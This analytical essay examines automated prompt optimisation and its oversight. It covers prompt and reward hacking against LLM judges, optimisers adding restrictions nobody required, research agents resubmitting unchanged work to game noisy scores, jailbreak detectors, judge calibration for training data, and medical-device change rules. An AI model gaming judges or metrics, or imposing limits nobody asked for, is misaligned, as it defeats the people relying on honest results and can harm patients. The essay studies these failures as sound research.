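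Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, measured a milder kind of gaming. They define "prompt hacking" as making the output more likely to pass by adding restrictions that the criteria don't require. One task required at least 50 sentences, but the optimised prompt required exactly 65. Other prompts banned words that the task allowed.

PrefPO presents an optimiser of the same name. It takes two prompts from a pool, runs both, and has a language model decide which output better meets a set of written criteria and explain why. In a second call, the model uses that explanation to rewrite the losing prompt. The method can work without labelled examples, but somebody still has to write the criteria.

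The researchers compared PrefPO with TextGrad on 148 writing tasks whose requirements a program can check, such as a word limit. GPT-4o, the task model, had failed each of them at least once in 20 attempts. The two optimisers rewrote the prompt for each task separately. A "minimal" version of PrefPO added an instruction for the rewriting model to change as little as possible.

| | Flagged as hacking | Average length compared with original | Tasks passed in all 20 runs |
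|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 86% | 14.7 times | 84.5% |
| PrefPO | 37% | 4.7 times | 82.4% |
| PrefPO, minimal changes | 31% | 2.2 times | 75.7% |

A judge based on GPT-4.1 flagged the prompts, and nobody checked its decisions against human ones. It also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts. One of these asked for a response in English, which was not among the criteria. The difference between 86% and 37% is therefore more informative than either figure alone. This comparison did not include GEPA, because GEPA looks for one prompt that suits many inputs.

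Some of the flagged behaviour is ordinary caution, like asking for 280 words when a form cuts off text after 300. But one of TextGrad's prompts shows where caution becomes harmful. The task was to write a poem about two people meeting in a coffee shop, with a set sentence as its last line. TextGrad's optimised prompt was 4,002 characters long and banned apostrophes, quotation marks, contractions and accented letters throughout the poem, presumably so that nothing could interfere with the check on the last line. PrefPO's prompt for the same task was 350 characters long, and both prompts passed every time.

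In a clinical pipeline, this kind of gaming might produce a prompt that forbids uncertain diagnoses so that the summary always fits the form. The figures above would not include such a case, because the researchers told the judge to ignore restrictions on content and consider only structure and format. Distyl AI, the researchers' employer, warns in a summary for practitioners, also titled *PrefPO* (2026), that hacked prompts are hard to spot because they look reasonable.

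Singhal and colleagues suggest that PrefPO hacks less because comparing two outputs is easier than scoring one, and because bad edits have less chance to accumulate. The second explanation seems more likely to matter. Both optimisers made 15 rounds of changes, but TextGrad kept revising a single prompt while PrefPO spread its revisions over a pool of prompts. Comparing prompts that had been rewritten the same number of times would show how much of the difference remains. Asking for minimal changes is an easy precaution, and a team that needs a clinician to read the prompt may accept a score a few points lower in return.

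### Faults that survive a careful reading

Short prompts can still mislead a reader. Biddulph's earlier post about the experiments, *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, describes cases where the editing model removed the main description of a hack but left phrases that still caused it. A prompt that called the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the answer from fake grading code more often. A style rule that recommended jargon such as "Neurological" and "Quantum" tended to make the model support delusions with pseudoscience. Worked examples of the bad behaviour also encouraged it. In all these cases, the editing reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

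The post answers that each search produces only one prompt, so a person has time to examine it closely and question anything odd. That is reasonable for the grading script, which does not belong in an exam question, but less convincing for a word like "neurological", which would look normal in a hospital's prompt. Testing is a safer check than reading. After removing an instruction, the team can run the edited prompt on cases where the unwanted behaviour was possible and count how often it still occurs.

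Such a test requires somebody to know which behaviour is unwanted, and so does the editing. Biddulph and Carroll gave their editing model a description of the hack, and in the word game it removed the instructions that suppressed self-criticism, as they had asked. But the edited prompt still contains instructions to link words through "the", "a" and "of", with the explanation that ordinary combinations such as "the car" are "acceptable and high-scoring". The game requires phrases whose meaning can't be worked out from the separate words, so "the car" clearly shouldn't count. GEPA had apparently found a second weakness in the judge. The instructions that exploit it are in plain English, but the editing model had been told to remove a different hack.

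A readable prompt also doesn't explain how the search arrived at it. *Reflection in the Dark* (Liu, Xia et al., 2026) calls GEPA's search a black box and reports that it lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 23.8% to 13.5% when it started from a defective seed prompt. Saving each version with the examples that led to it would help a reviewer see why a rule is there. Another commenter on Biddulph's post proposed training the edited prompt's behaviour into the model's weights to save computing costs. That would lose much of the advantage of a readable prompt, because a team that later found a bad rule would have to retrain the model instead of deleting a sentence.

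### A triage prompt that copies past mistakes

The faults so far came from tricks that fooled a judge. A metric can also reward the wrong behaviour when it accurately measures agreement with bad records. For example, a hypothetical clinic wants a model to decide which patient messages need an urgent heart referral. It has 1,000 old messages and scores the model on how often it agrees with what staff decided at the time.

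Suppose that 100 of these patients really needed a referral. Seventy of them mentioned chest pain, and the staff referred them all. The other 30 described only breathlessness or nausea, and the staff referred 6 of them. Nobody else got a referral. Now compare a prompt that refers only patients with chest pain to one that makes the right decision every time:

| | Chest pain only | Always right |
|---|---|---|
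| Agreement with past decisions | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| Patients in need who get a referral | 70 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| "False alarms" according to the records | 0 | 24 |

The optimiser will choose the prompt that misses 30 patients. If it had started from the perfect prompt, the reflector would have read 24 supposed false alarms and looked for a common pattern. It might then have added a rule such as "Treat breathlessness or nausea as routine unless the patient also reports chest pain." Adding that rule would be reward hacking by Biddulph and Carroll's definition, because it would raise the measured score and lower the one that matters, even though the prompt contains no reference to a score or a trick.

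A prompt engineer would see a clear, specific rule supported by test results. An editing model told to look for attempts to fool the judge would find none. The staff who made the original decisions might well approve the rule, because it describes what they have always done. A cardiologist from outside the clinic would be more likely to object, knowing that a heart attack doesn't always cause chest pain. An analyst who linked the old messages to later hospital admissions could also object, if the clinic could trace the patients it had not referred.

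The cardiologist has that chance only if the optimiser has written a rule, which DSPy's search on the Reddit posts could not do. Besides the danger from bad records, corrupted feedback can also steer an optimised prompt, as Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues found in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2026).

Reviewing only the disagreements, as the Boston team did, would not reveal the problem either. The chest-pain prompt's answers differ from the records for only 6 patients, those with other symptoms whom the staff did refer. The staff did not refer the remaining 24 patients with other symptoms, so the prompt's answers match the records for them. The cardiologist would therefore need to review a sample of the agreements too.

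## Jailbreak detection and alignment training data

AI developers also rely on prompts for their own safety work. They can prompt a model to screen requests sent to another model, or to write text from which a new model will learn its values. Mistakes in that text are hard to undo after training. A 2025 study of screening gave the optimiser 50 training examples, and a 2026 study of training data used an optimised prompt to generate 51 million short texts.

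### Detecting jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a request worded to get round a model's rules. In *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?*, Lemos, Alves and Ferraz (2025) compared several ways of detecting jailbreaks with GPT-4o-mini. They drew 50 prompts for training and 60 for development from a public collection of 6,142, of which 666 were jailbreaks. They tested the results on 50 prompts. Each set was half jailbreaks and half ordinary prompts.

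They wrote one prompt by hand and built the other detectors in DSPy. The basic DSPy program has the model reason step by step about whether a prompt is a jailbreak. The optimised version adds worked examples, which DSPy chose with the same kind of random search as on the Reddit posts, using sensitivity as the metric. A third, unoptimised version queries the model several times and takes the majority answer.

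| | Accuracy | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 59.0% | 72.4% | 100% | 84.0% | 4 |
| Basic DSPy program | 82.9% | 77.7% | 82.4% | 80.2% | 8 |
| Optimised DSPy program | 93.2% | 86.4% | 100% | 92.7% | 6 |
| Majority vote, not optimised | 90.0% | 89.2% | 92.6% | 91.0% | 2 |

The last column counts test prompts that went unanswered because the content filter on Azure, the cloud service running the model, blocked them.

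The hand-written prompt's accuracy of 59% must be a mistake. With 46 prompts answered, its precision and sensitivity fit only one set of whole numbers, which gives an accuracy of 38/46, or 83%. The same calculation for the other two programs gives these errors:

| | Jailbreaks missed | Ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 0 of 21 | 8 of 25 |
| Basic DSPy program | 3 of 17 | 4 of 24 or 25 |
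| Optimised DSPy program | 0 of 19 | 3 of 25 |

(The majority-vote scores don't fit the test set. A sensitivity of 92.6% requires at least 27 jailbreaks, and a balanced set of 50 has 25.)

Lemos and colleagues write that even the unoptimised DSPy program did better than the manual prompt. With the corrected accuracy, however, the two are level, and the manual prompt has the higher F1. It also had no false negatives, which is probably more important in a safety filter.

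The optimised program looks better than the manual prompt, with five fewer false alarms and no misses, but the difference could be due to chance. Even if it cleared five ordinary prompts that the manual prompt had flagged and made no new errors, a split that uneven would occur in about one in 16 tests if the two were equally accurate. Its perfect sensitivity is also uncertain. With 19 jailbreaks, the 95% confidence interval extends down to 82%, so the program could miss nearly one in five.

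Every blocked prompt also appears to have been a jailbreak, since the blocked prompts and answered jailbreaks add up to 25 for each program. The three programs therefore processed different sets of jailbreaks, probably without some of the most blatant ones. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the filter partly explains the high sensitivity.

False alarms would be the main problem in practice. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were jailbreaks and the error rates stayed the same, the optimised program would wrongly flag about 119 ordinary requests and the hand-written prompt about 317. A company couldn't refuse every flagged request, but it could send them to a slower, more careful check.

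### Why the hand-written prompt raised false alarms

The manual prompt lists seven principles for a helpful and law-abiding assistant, followed by instructions to label each request and to answer it if it is not a jailbreak. It also includes an instruction to refuse "sensitive topics" and label them as jailbreaks. This definition is wrong because a person can ask about a sensitive topic without trying to get round any rule, and it may have caused some of the eight false alarms. Like the engineer's rule about entrapment, it is a mistake about the subject matter rather than the wording, and someone who handled such requests for a living would probably have caught it.

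The manual prompt also has no instruction to reason and no worked examples, though a person could have pasted in a dozen labelled prompts in a few minutes. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of automatic search from the effect of including any examples.

Lemos and colleagues had planned to optimise the instructions as well, but Azure's filter blocked most of the requests during the search, so they searched only over examples. Like the search on the Reddit posts, this one therefore did not test self-reflection. A team that optimises a safety filter needs a model service that accepts harmful text, because otherwise the optimiser learns only from the examples that the service does not block.

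Choosing sensitivity as the only metric was risky, since a program that flagged everything would get a perfect score. The choice of metric mattered in another task from the same study, in which GPT-4o-mini had to spot faulty computer code. With the unoptimised prompt, it caught every faulty piece but also flagged a lot of good code, so its accuracy was 64%. Optimising for sensitivity raised accuracy to 70%. Optimising for accuracy raised it to 82%, and sensitivity was only about a point lower than when the prompt was optimised for sensitivity.

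A carefully written manual prompt scored 46% at finding contradictions inside prompts, and an optimised one scored 64%. When the researchers gave the optimiser their own rules about which contradictions to look for, the score rose to 77%. Such rules are the sort of knowledge a domain expert contributes, but the evidence is weak because the test set had 13 examples and the researchers had already changed their instructions after studying mistakes on it.

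### An optimised prompt for training data

Developers usually teach a language model how to behave after it has learned from a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to teach values from the start. They inserted a short first-person comment, written as if by the future assistant, into about one document in ten. Each comment, or "reflection", discusses the document in light of a constitution with 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, dignity and harm.

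A model called the generator wrote the reflections. Nobody could read 51 million of them, so their quality depended heavily on the generator's prompt. The researchers developed it as follows:

1. They wrote prompts for several candidate generators and collected sample reflections.
2. Six of the paper's authors wrote 120 reviews of 83 reflections. They scored relevance, specificity, grounding in the constitution, and tone, and accepted or rejected each reflection.
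3. They had another model, Kimi K2.5, judge reflections by the same criteria. Over about 50 revisions, they adjusted the judge's prompt to bring its verdicts closer to their own.
4. They froze the judge.
5. An agent then rewrote each generator's prompt on its own. It generated reflections for new documents, had the judge score them, studied the failures, made an edit and tested again, for up to about ten revisions.
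6. The judge compared four finalists on 5,000 documents. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B won, with 95.4% of its reflections accepted, and wrote the reflections for the training data.

The fifth step is the familiar loop, with the generator as task model and the agent as reflector. The work people put into the judge before the loop began is unusual.

An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed many of the changes to the judge's prompt. The researchers compared the judge's reasoning with the reviewers' notes and rejected edits that gave the right score for the wrong reason, which a program that measured only agreement would have kept.

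### What kappa measures

After calibration, the judge and the reviewers agreed on about 80% of verdicts. That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because two raters who both accept most reflections will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Minder and colleagues report that kappa rose from 0.37 to 0.55. The following counts are an illustration that fits the final figures:

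| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 57 | 10 | 67 |
| People reject | 10 | 23 | 33 |
| Total | 67 | 33 | 100 |

The judge and the reviewers agree on 57 + 23 = 80 reflections. If the judge accepted 67% of reflections at random, both would accept 0.67 × 0.67 = 45% of them and both would reject 0.33 × 0.33 = 11%, so they would agree on 56% by chance. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.55. A judge that accepted everything would agree with the reviewers 67% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

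If chance agreement stayed at 56%, the starting kappa of 0.37 corresponds to 72% agreement. Fifty revisions would then have added about eight matching verdicts per hundred, a modest gain that is hard to measure on 83 reflections. Rerunning the same judge prompt could move kappa by about 0.13. Minder and colleagues knew this, so they tested changes one at a time and ignored small movements. They also describe the kappa figures as illustrative, because they added reviews and changed the guidelines during calibration, and calculated some of the values afterwards.

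An optimiser without such precautions can exploit noise in the scores. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, monitored AI agents that were trying to raise safety scores and flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted something unchanged to try for a higher score by chance.

Whether 0.55 is good enough also depends on how well the reviewers agree with each other. If two reviewers typically reached 0.6, the judge would agree with them almost as well as they agree with each other, but if they reached 0.9, it would be missing a lot that people can see.

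### Failures the agent fixed

The candidate generators had much the same problems. The most common reason for rejection was that the reflection did not cite the article relevant to a concern identified in the analysis. The generators most often broke the rule about voice, for example by using the third person where the first was required. Some reflections summarised the document without discussing any values, and others opened with a stock phrase that suited any topic.

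The agent also dealt with several smaller faults. Generators put citations in the wrong kind of brackets, referred to the constitution or to their own task, and included comments that the text had been cut off. They also wrote long reflections on harmless documents, so the agent limited those reflections to one short sentence.

A prompt engineer could have made all these corrections, but would have taken longer to do so for several generators. The agent relied on scoring criteria set by people, which already penalised summaries, stock openings and missing citations. The listed failures do not include reflections that drew the wrong moral conclusion from a document, so either the generators rarely produced them or the judge rarely detected them.

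At least two of the agent's fixes probably affected the trained model. In tests with a smaller model, the researchers replaced all the reflections with either summaries or third-person reflections. In both cases, the model did little better on a test of how well it followed the constitution than one trained without reflections. This suggests that the agent's fixes were more than stylistic, though the tests didn't measure how much harm a small share of bad reflections would do.

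The full method also seems to work. In moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the 3-billion-parameter model trained with reflections from the start chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than a model trained without them. The experiments varied what the reflections contained and where they appeared, but not which version of the prompt produced them. It is therefore unknown how much of the benefit came from the agent's revisions.

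### Errors that a judge at 0.55 lets through

In the table above, the judge accepts 10 of the 33 reflections that people reject (30%) and rejects 10 of the 67 that people accept (15%). At those error rates, it would have accepted only about 85% of the final generator's reflections even if every one had been good. It actually accepted 95.4%, so its error rates must have been different on the optimised reflections. They may have been so clearly good that the judge seldom made a mistake, or the agent may have learned what this judge accepts, which is a milder form of gaming it.

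A more lenient judge would also fit the published figures. If all 20 disagreements per hundred were bad reflections that the judge accepted, it would pass about half of everything people reject. An acceptance rate of 95.4% would then mean that people would reject about 9% of the reflections, or over 4 million across 51.4 million documents. The real number could be much lower, partly because the 5,000 test documents included a higher share of harmful ones than the training data, and those were harder to write about.

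The researchers used the judge to improve the prompt and choose the generator, not to filter the training data. They then trained on practically every reflection the generator produced, including ones the judge would have rejected.

If the judge's errors are random, they probably do little harm, because the model trains on many more good reflections than bad ones. Consistent errors are more worrying. If the judge regularly accepted reflections that were preachy or cited an impressive but irrelevant article, the agent would have no reason to correct these faults and might even encourage them. The same fault could then appear in millions of documents, and the model could learn it as part of the assistant's character. The agent tested each revision on new documents, which prevents overfitting to particular documents but not to the judge.

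Freezing the judge was still sensible because it kept scores comparable between revisions and prevented the agent from raising them by making the judge more lenient. But it also preserved the judge's blind spots. The natural remedy is to have people review a few hundred reflections from the final generator without seeing the judge's verdicts. If they rejected 27 out of 300, the share they would reject across all reflections would probably be between 6% and 13%. That is perhaps two or three times the reviewing the authors had already done, and very little compared with the 13,000 hours of processor time used to generate the reflections.

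Outside reviewers would be useful for this check because all six original reviewers were authors of the paper. A judge calibrated against them learns their shared preferences, including any that other people would dispute.

Minder and colleagues wanted reflections on all the harmful documents, but the classifier that identified them raised many false alarms. When Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked 975 documents from the most severe category, it agreed with that rating for only 2.7% and found 61% harmless. Typical mistakes were source code and chemical safety data sheets. The researchers kept a low threshold anyway, because a false alarm only adds a reflection to a harmless text, whereas a miss leaves a harmful one without any. However, they checked only flagged documents, so they don't know how many harmful ones the classifier missed.

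### Measured failures and research judgement

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, shows a similar division of labour. Chen and colleagues had agents develop training methods to reduce ten well-measured failures, such as deception and flattery. Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of these, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents, whose result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after a test. People had also chosen the benchmarks, and frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that human researchers are still needed to decide which metrics are worth maximising. Models have done worse when they had to judge the research itself. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*,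 collected 92 pairs of safety research proposals in which experienced researchers clearly preferred one. The best model chose the same proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher and 50% for guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, among the best models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the best model had also put in little effort, so the results may understate what both can do.

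## Approving and updating a prompt in a medical device

The agent in Minder and colleagues' study could use its improved prompts immediately. A company that sells screening software to hospitals usually can't do this, because a regulator has cleared the product in a particular form. Regulators designed most of the rules for changing such software with retrained models in mind, and prompts hardly appear in them.

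A device's maker is responsible for the whole product, including any instructions that a machine wrote, even if it uses another firm's model. The FDA is considering a scheme in which model developers could confidentially file details of their training data, known failures and update policy. The device's maker would still have to prove that the device works, as the regulatory consultancy Innolitics explains in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

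*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* recommends holding each party accountable for what it controls. Physicians would answer for decisions about individual patients, hospitals for local testing and monitoring, and developers for the model's design. An optimiser makes that division less clear, because a hospital that runs one on a product it has bought is doing part of the developer's work.

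### Change control plans in the United States

A maker normally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan is an exception, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. The maker describes future changes in its original submission, and if the FDA authorises the plan, it can make them later without applying again. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts:

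- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for developing, validating and introducing them;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The changes in the plan have to be specific and verifiable and stay within the device's intended use (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A change that falls outside the plan or misses its acceptance criteria needs a new submission. According to Healthcare Dive, makers should also state whether they will introduce changes automatically or manually, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

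Under FDA's 2024 version of the guidance, which the 2025 version replaced, test data should be independent of the data used to build and tune the model, and should generally come from different sites. The Boston team's test patients came from the same hospital group as its refinement patients, so its test data would not meet that standard.

The scope and definitions in the 2024 version refer to changes to "the AI model" and do not mention prompts. It is still reasonable to infer that a plan could cover a rewritten prompt, because a plan covers modifications to a device and the prompt is part of the device. Nobody knows in advance what an optimiser will write, so the maker would have to specify the procedure and its limits rather than the new wording: the data, the metric, the acceptance criteria and the parts of the prompt that may change. For example, a plan might let the optimiser clarify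 how to treat old symptoms but forbid it to change the definition of a case.

Some prompt changes might need no plan, because the maker only has to document a change internally if it could not significantly affect safety or effectiveness. But the length of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, as the one-sentence rule about explicit statements showed on the Reddit posts.

The most direct official discussion of prompts is in *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, a report on a meeting that the UK's medicines and devices regulator, MHRA, held in February 2026. Participants thought a plan could probably cover prompt refinements if the maker documented them and performance stayed within agreed limits. They considered a new version of the underlying model riskier and usually outside a plan's scope. The report is explicitly not MHRA policy, and UK device law does not yet formally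 include such plans.

Murin's results partly support that ranking, because switching models changed far more answers than switching prompts. But an optimiser can also change the rules for deciding a case. In the Boston preprint, a single new prompt greatly changed specificity with the same model. Setting limits on measured performance is therefore more useful than assuming that prompt changes are generally minor.

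In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists three sources of change that the FDA paper covers: the maker's own updates, a model that keeps evolving, and updates by an outside supplier. A supplier's model can affect when the device refuses to answer and how it formats its output, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). If an update made a model more likely to refuse to discuss self-harm, a suicide-risk screener that uses it could start missing cases even if its prompt stayed the same.

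The paper asks how to handle such updates but does not settle the question. FDA's web page for it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on 19 October 2026. Dabek and colleagues found that even for conventional AI devices, most makers do not use change control plans, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

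### Planned and unplanned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction between planned and unplanned changes. Article 3 defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider (the company responsible for the system) did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

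These provisions do not mention prompts either. By inference, a new prompt would probably not count as a substantial modification if the original assessment had covered the rewriting procedure and its limits, but an unplanned rewrite that lowered accuracy below the documented level probably would. It is debatable whether a program "learns" when it rewrites its prompt but keeps the same weights, but this may not matter much because the general definition already excludes planned changes.

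Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that ran its own optimiser on a purchased screening tool could therefore become the tool's legal provider if the new prompt went beyond what the original company had planned.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them in use can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to read a new prompt before release. But Article 17 requires the provider to have procedures for managing modifications, and a company could include such a review in them.

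These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, as 2 August 2028. Stand-alone high-risk systems, which the Act lists as including emergency patient triage, have until 2 December 2027. Existing medical device law applies in the meantime.

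The rules may change again before 2028. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a pending European Commission proposal that would make device law the main framework for these products.

### ELCAP and the clinician's final authority

Hospitals also have professional guidance from the European Society for Medical Oncology. Its *ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* (2025), known as ELCAP, contains recommendations agreed on by 20 experts. It distinguishes tools for patients, tools for health professionals, and background systems that work inside a hospital's records. A program that scans notes for errors or signs of dementia belongs to the last group, though ELCAP covers only cancer care and is not law.

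Hospitals should test background systems before use, monitor them for bias and changes in performance, and validate them again when processes or data sources change, according to Healthcare in Europe's *New 3-tier framework sets safety standards for LLMs in oncology*. That summary does not mention prompts or model updates, but treating either as a change of process is a natural inference. Clinicians should also know that such a system is running. Miriam Koopman, a co-author of ELCAP, told ESMO Daily Reporter that many hospitals already have language models running in their record systems.

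Myles and colleagues quote a passage from ELCAP under which background systems could catch errors early but clinicians should keep final authority. Final authority works well for false alarms, because a clinician can look at a flagged patient and disagree. It protects much less against misses, because a clinician has nothing to overrule when the program fails to flag a patient, unless somebody also checks a sample of the unflagged patients.

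Clinicians' authority over the output can weaken even when they review it. Participants in the MHRA workshop warned that people may check less thoroughly as they grow used to a system. They suggested monitoring review times and the amount of feedback, although both can fall for other reasons.

### Updating the prompt after a model change

Suppose a company sells a program that reads hospital notes and flags patients for memory testing. It finds 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of other patients. The company's authorised plan allows a new prompt only if the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity lies entirely above 85%, with a similar limit for specificity. Then the supplier updates the task model, and sensitivity falls to 80% while specificity stays the same.

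The fall would be hard to notice in daily use. If 100 of every 1,000 patients have a cognitive concern, the program used to flag 135 patients (90 correctly and 45 wrongly) and now flags 125 (80 correctly and 45 wrongly). That drop of 10 is within normal chance variation, since the count has a standard deviation of about 11. The company therefore needs a stored set of labelled cases that it can rerun. In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether nightly reruns would be enough to catch an unannounced change by a cloud provider.

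The table shows one way to divide the work, based on the mistakes in the earlier cases. None of the official texts prescribes this division.

| Step | Can run unattended | Needs a named person |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fall | Rerun stored cases, record the model version, raise an alarm | |
| Protect patients | Return to the previous model version, if the plan allows it | Safety lead decides whether to suspend the program |
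| Check the plan | | Regulatory lead decides whether it covers the new model and prompt |
| Collect fresh cases | Draw a random sample of patients | Clinicians label them without seeing the program's answers |
| Rewrite the prompt | Run the optimiser on training and validation cases | |
| Review the prompt | Mark every difference from the approved version | Domain expert accepts or rejects each changed rule |
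| Test it | Run it once on unused cases and apply the plan's limits | |
| Release it | Run it alongside the old version without showing its answers | Safety lead approves its use |
| Monitor it | Rerun stored cases and track the number of flags | Clinicians check samples of flagged and unflagged patients |

Returning to the old model is the quickest protection, but it works only if the supplier still offers that version. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* recommends fixing the model version and revalidating it periodically. The company should also check that the drop in performance persists before rewriting anything, because the sudden drop that Yang and Li saw on GPQA later reversed.

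Checking the plan could be the hardest step. A plan that covers new prompts may not cover the new model they run on, and the company can't release one without the other. Plans are also meant for anticipated changes and, according to the MHRA report, are not generally a way to respond to device failures. A careful company would include supplier updates in its original plan and propose testing each new combination of model and prompt. Whether the FDA would authorise that is uncertain.

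The fresh cases take the most human work. At 10% prevalence, a random sample needs about 3,000 patients to yield 300 true cases. Taking the true cases from patients the program had already flagged would require much less work, but that set would contain none of the cases it missed. The old version would appear to have perfect sensitivity, and the optimiser would have no missed cases to learn from.

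A language model could reduce the labelling work, and the FDA's discussion paper allows for a model to act as adjudicator. According to Innolitics, the adjudicator would have to be independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer. Participants in the MHRA workshop warned that an evaluating model may share blind spots with the model it evaluates, so clinicians would still need to check a sample of its labels.

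Suppose the new prompt finds 273 of 300 true cases in the test set. Its sensitivity is 91%, with a confidence interval from 87% to 94%, so it passes. If it had found 91 of 100, the sensitivity would be the same, but the interval would start at 84%, too low to pass. After a failure, the company needs new test cases for its next attempt.

### A fixed prompt or one that keeps changing

The company could instead let the optimiser rewrite the prompt while the program is in use. The FDA's 2024 guidance covers changes made automatically by software as well as those made by people, and the EU rule on systems that continue to learn also allows for automatic changes. Under both, the maker is expected to have set limits on the changes beforehand.

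Speed is the main argument for continual rewriting. If the program above screens 1,000 patients a week and fresh labels take eight weeks, the fall in sensitivity causes about 80 extra misses before a new prompt is ready. An automatic rewrite might prevent some of them, but so would returning to the old model or keeping recently labelled cases in reserve.

Feedback collected during use is a serious problem because doctors examine the patients whom the program flags, so the optimiser learns about false alarms but about few of the misses. Suppose the program flags 90 true cases and 45 false alarms before a rewrite of the prompt, and 80 true cases and 20 false alarms after it. Precision rises from 67% to 80%, but the program misses ten more patients. If the optimiser keeps learning from this feedback, it will tend to make the prompt flag fewer patients. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers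 to reduce the risk of such feedback loops in systems that continue to learn.

Small losses can also accumulate. If each new prompt is allowed to be two percentage points less sensitive than the one before it, sensitivity can fall from 90% to 80% in five updates without breaking the rule. Participants in the MHRA workshop wanted plans to state when the combined effect of many changes requires a new assessment. Comparing every prompt with the originally approved version would prevent much of this drift. Similarly, when a competitor seeks FDA clearance by comparison with an existing device, it must use the version of that device from before any changes made under its plan.

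A fixed prompt is easier to investigate after an error than one that is continually rewritten. Myles and colleagues point out that a hospital can store the fixed prompt for auditing. Continual rewriting makes the reflector part of the running device. The reflector needs access to patients' notes, and updating it could change the prompts it writes. The hospital must also record which version of the prompt it used for each note. A domain expert may be able to review a new prompt every few months, but probably not every night.

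The FDA's discussion paper raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, strongly supports this and argues that a study before release tests only one version of a model. That criticism of a single test is fair, but monitoring can replace the test only if it measures what the model misses.

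For most screening tools, a fixed prompt with planned updates seems the better choice. The optimiser can still run continually on a separate copy and propose a new version whenever it finds an improvement, as long as the new version isn't used for patients' results until it has passed the test and somebody has approved it. If each of fifty hospitals had its own prompt, testing them all as thoroughly as in the example would take 15,000 labelled true cases, so a company might reasonably offer one prompt to all of them and accept slightly lower performance at some.
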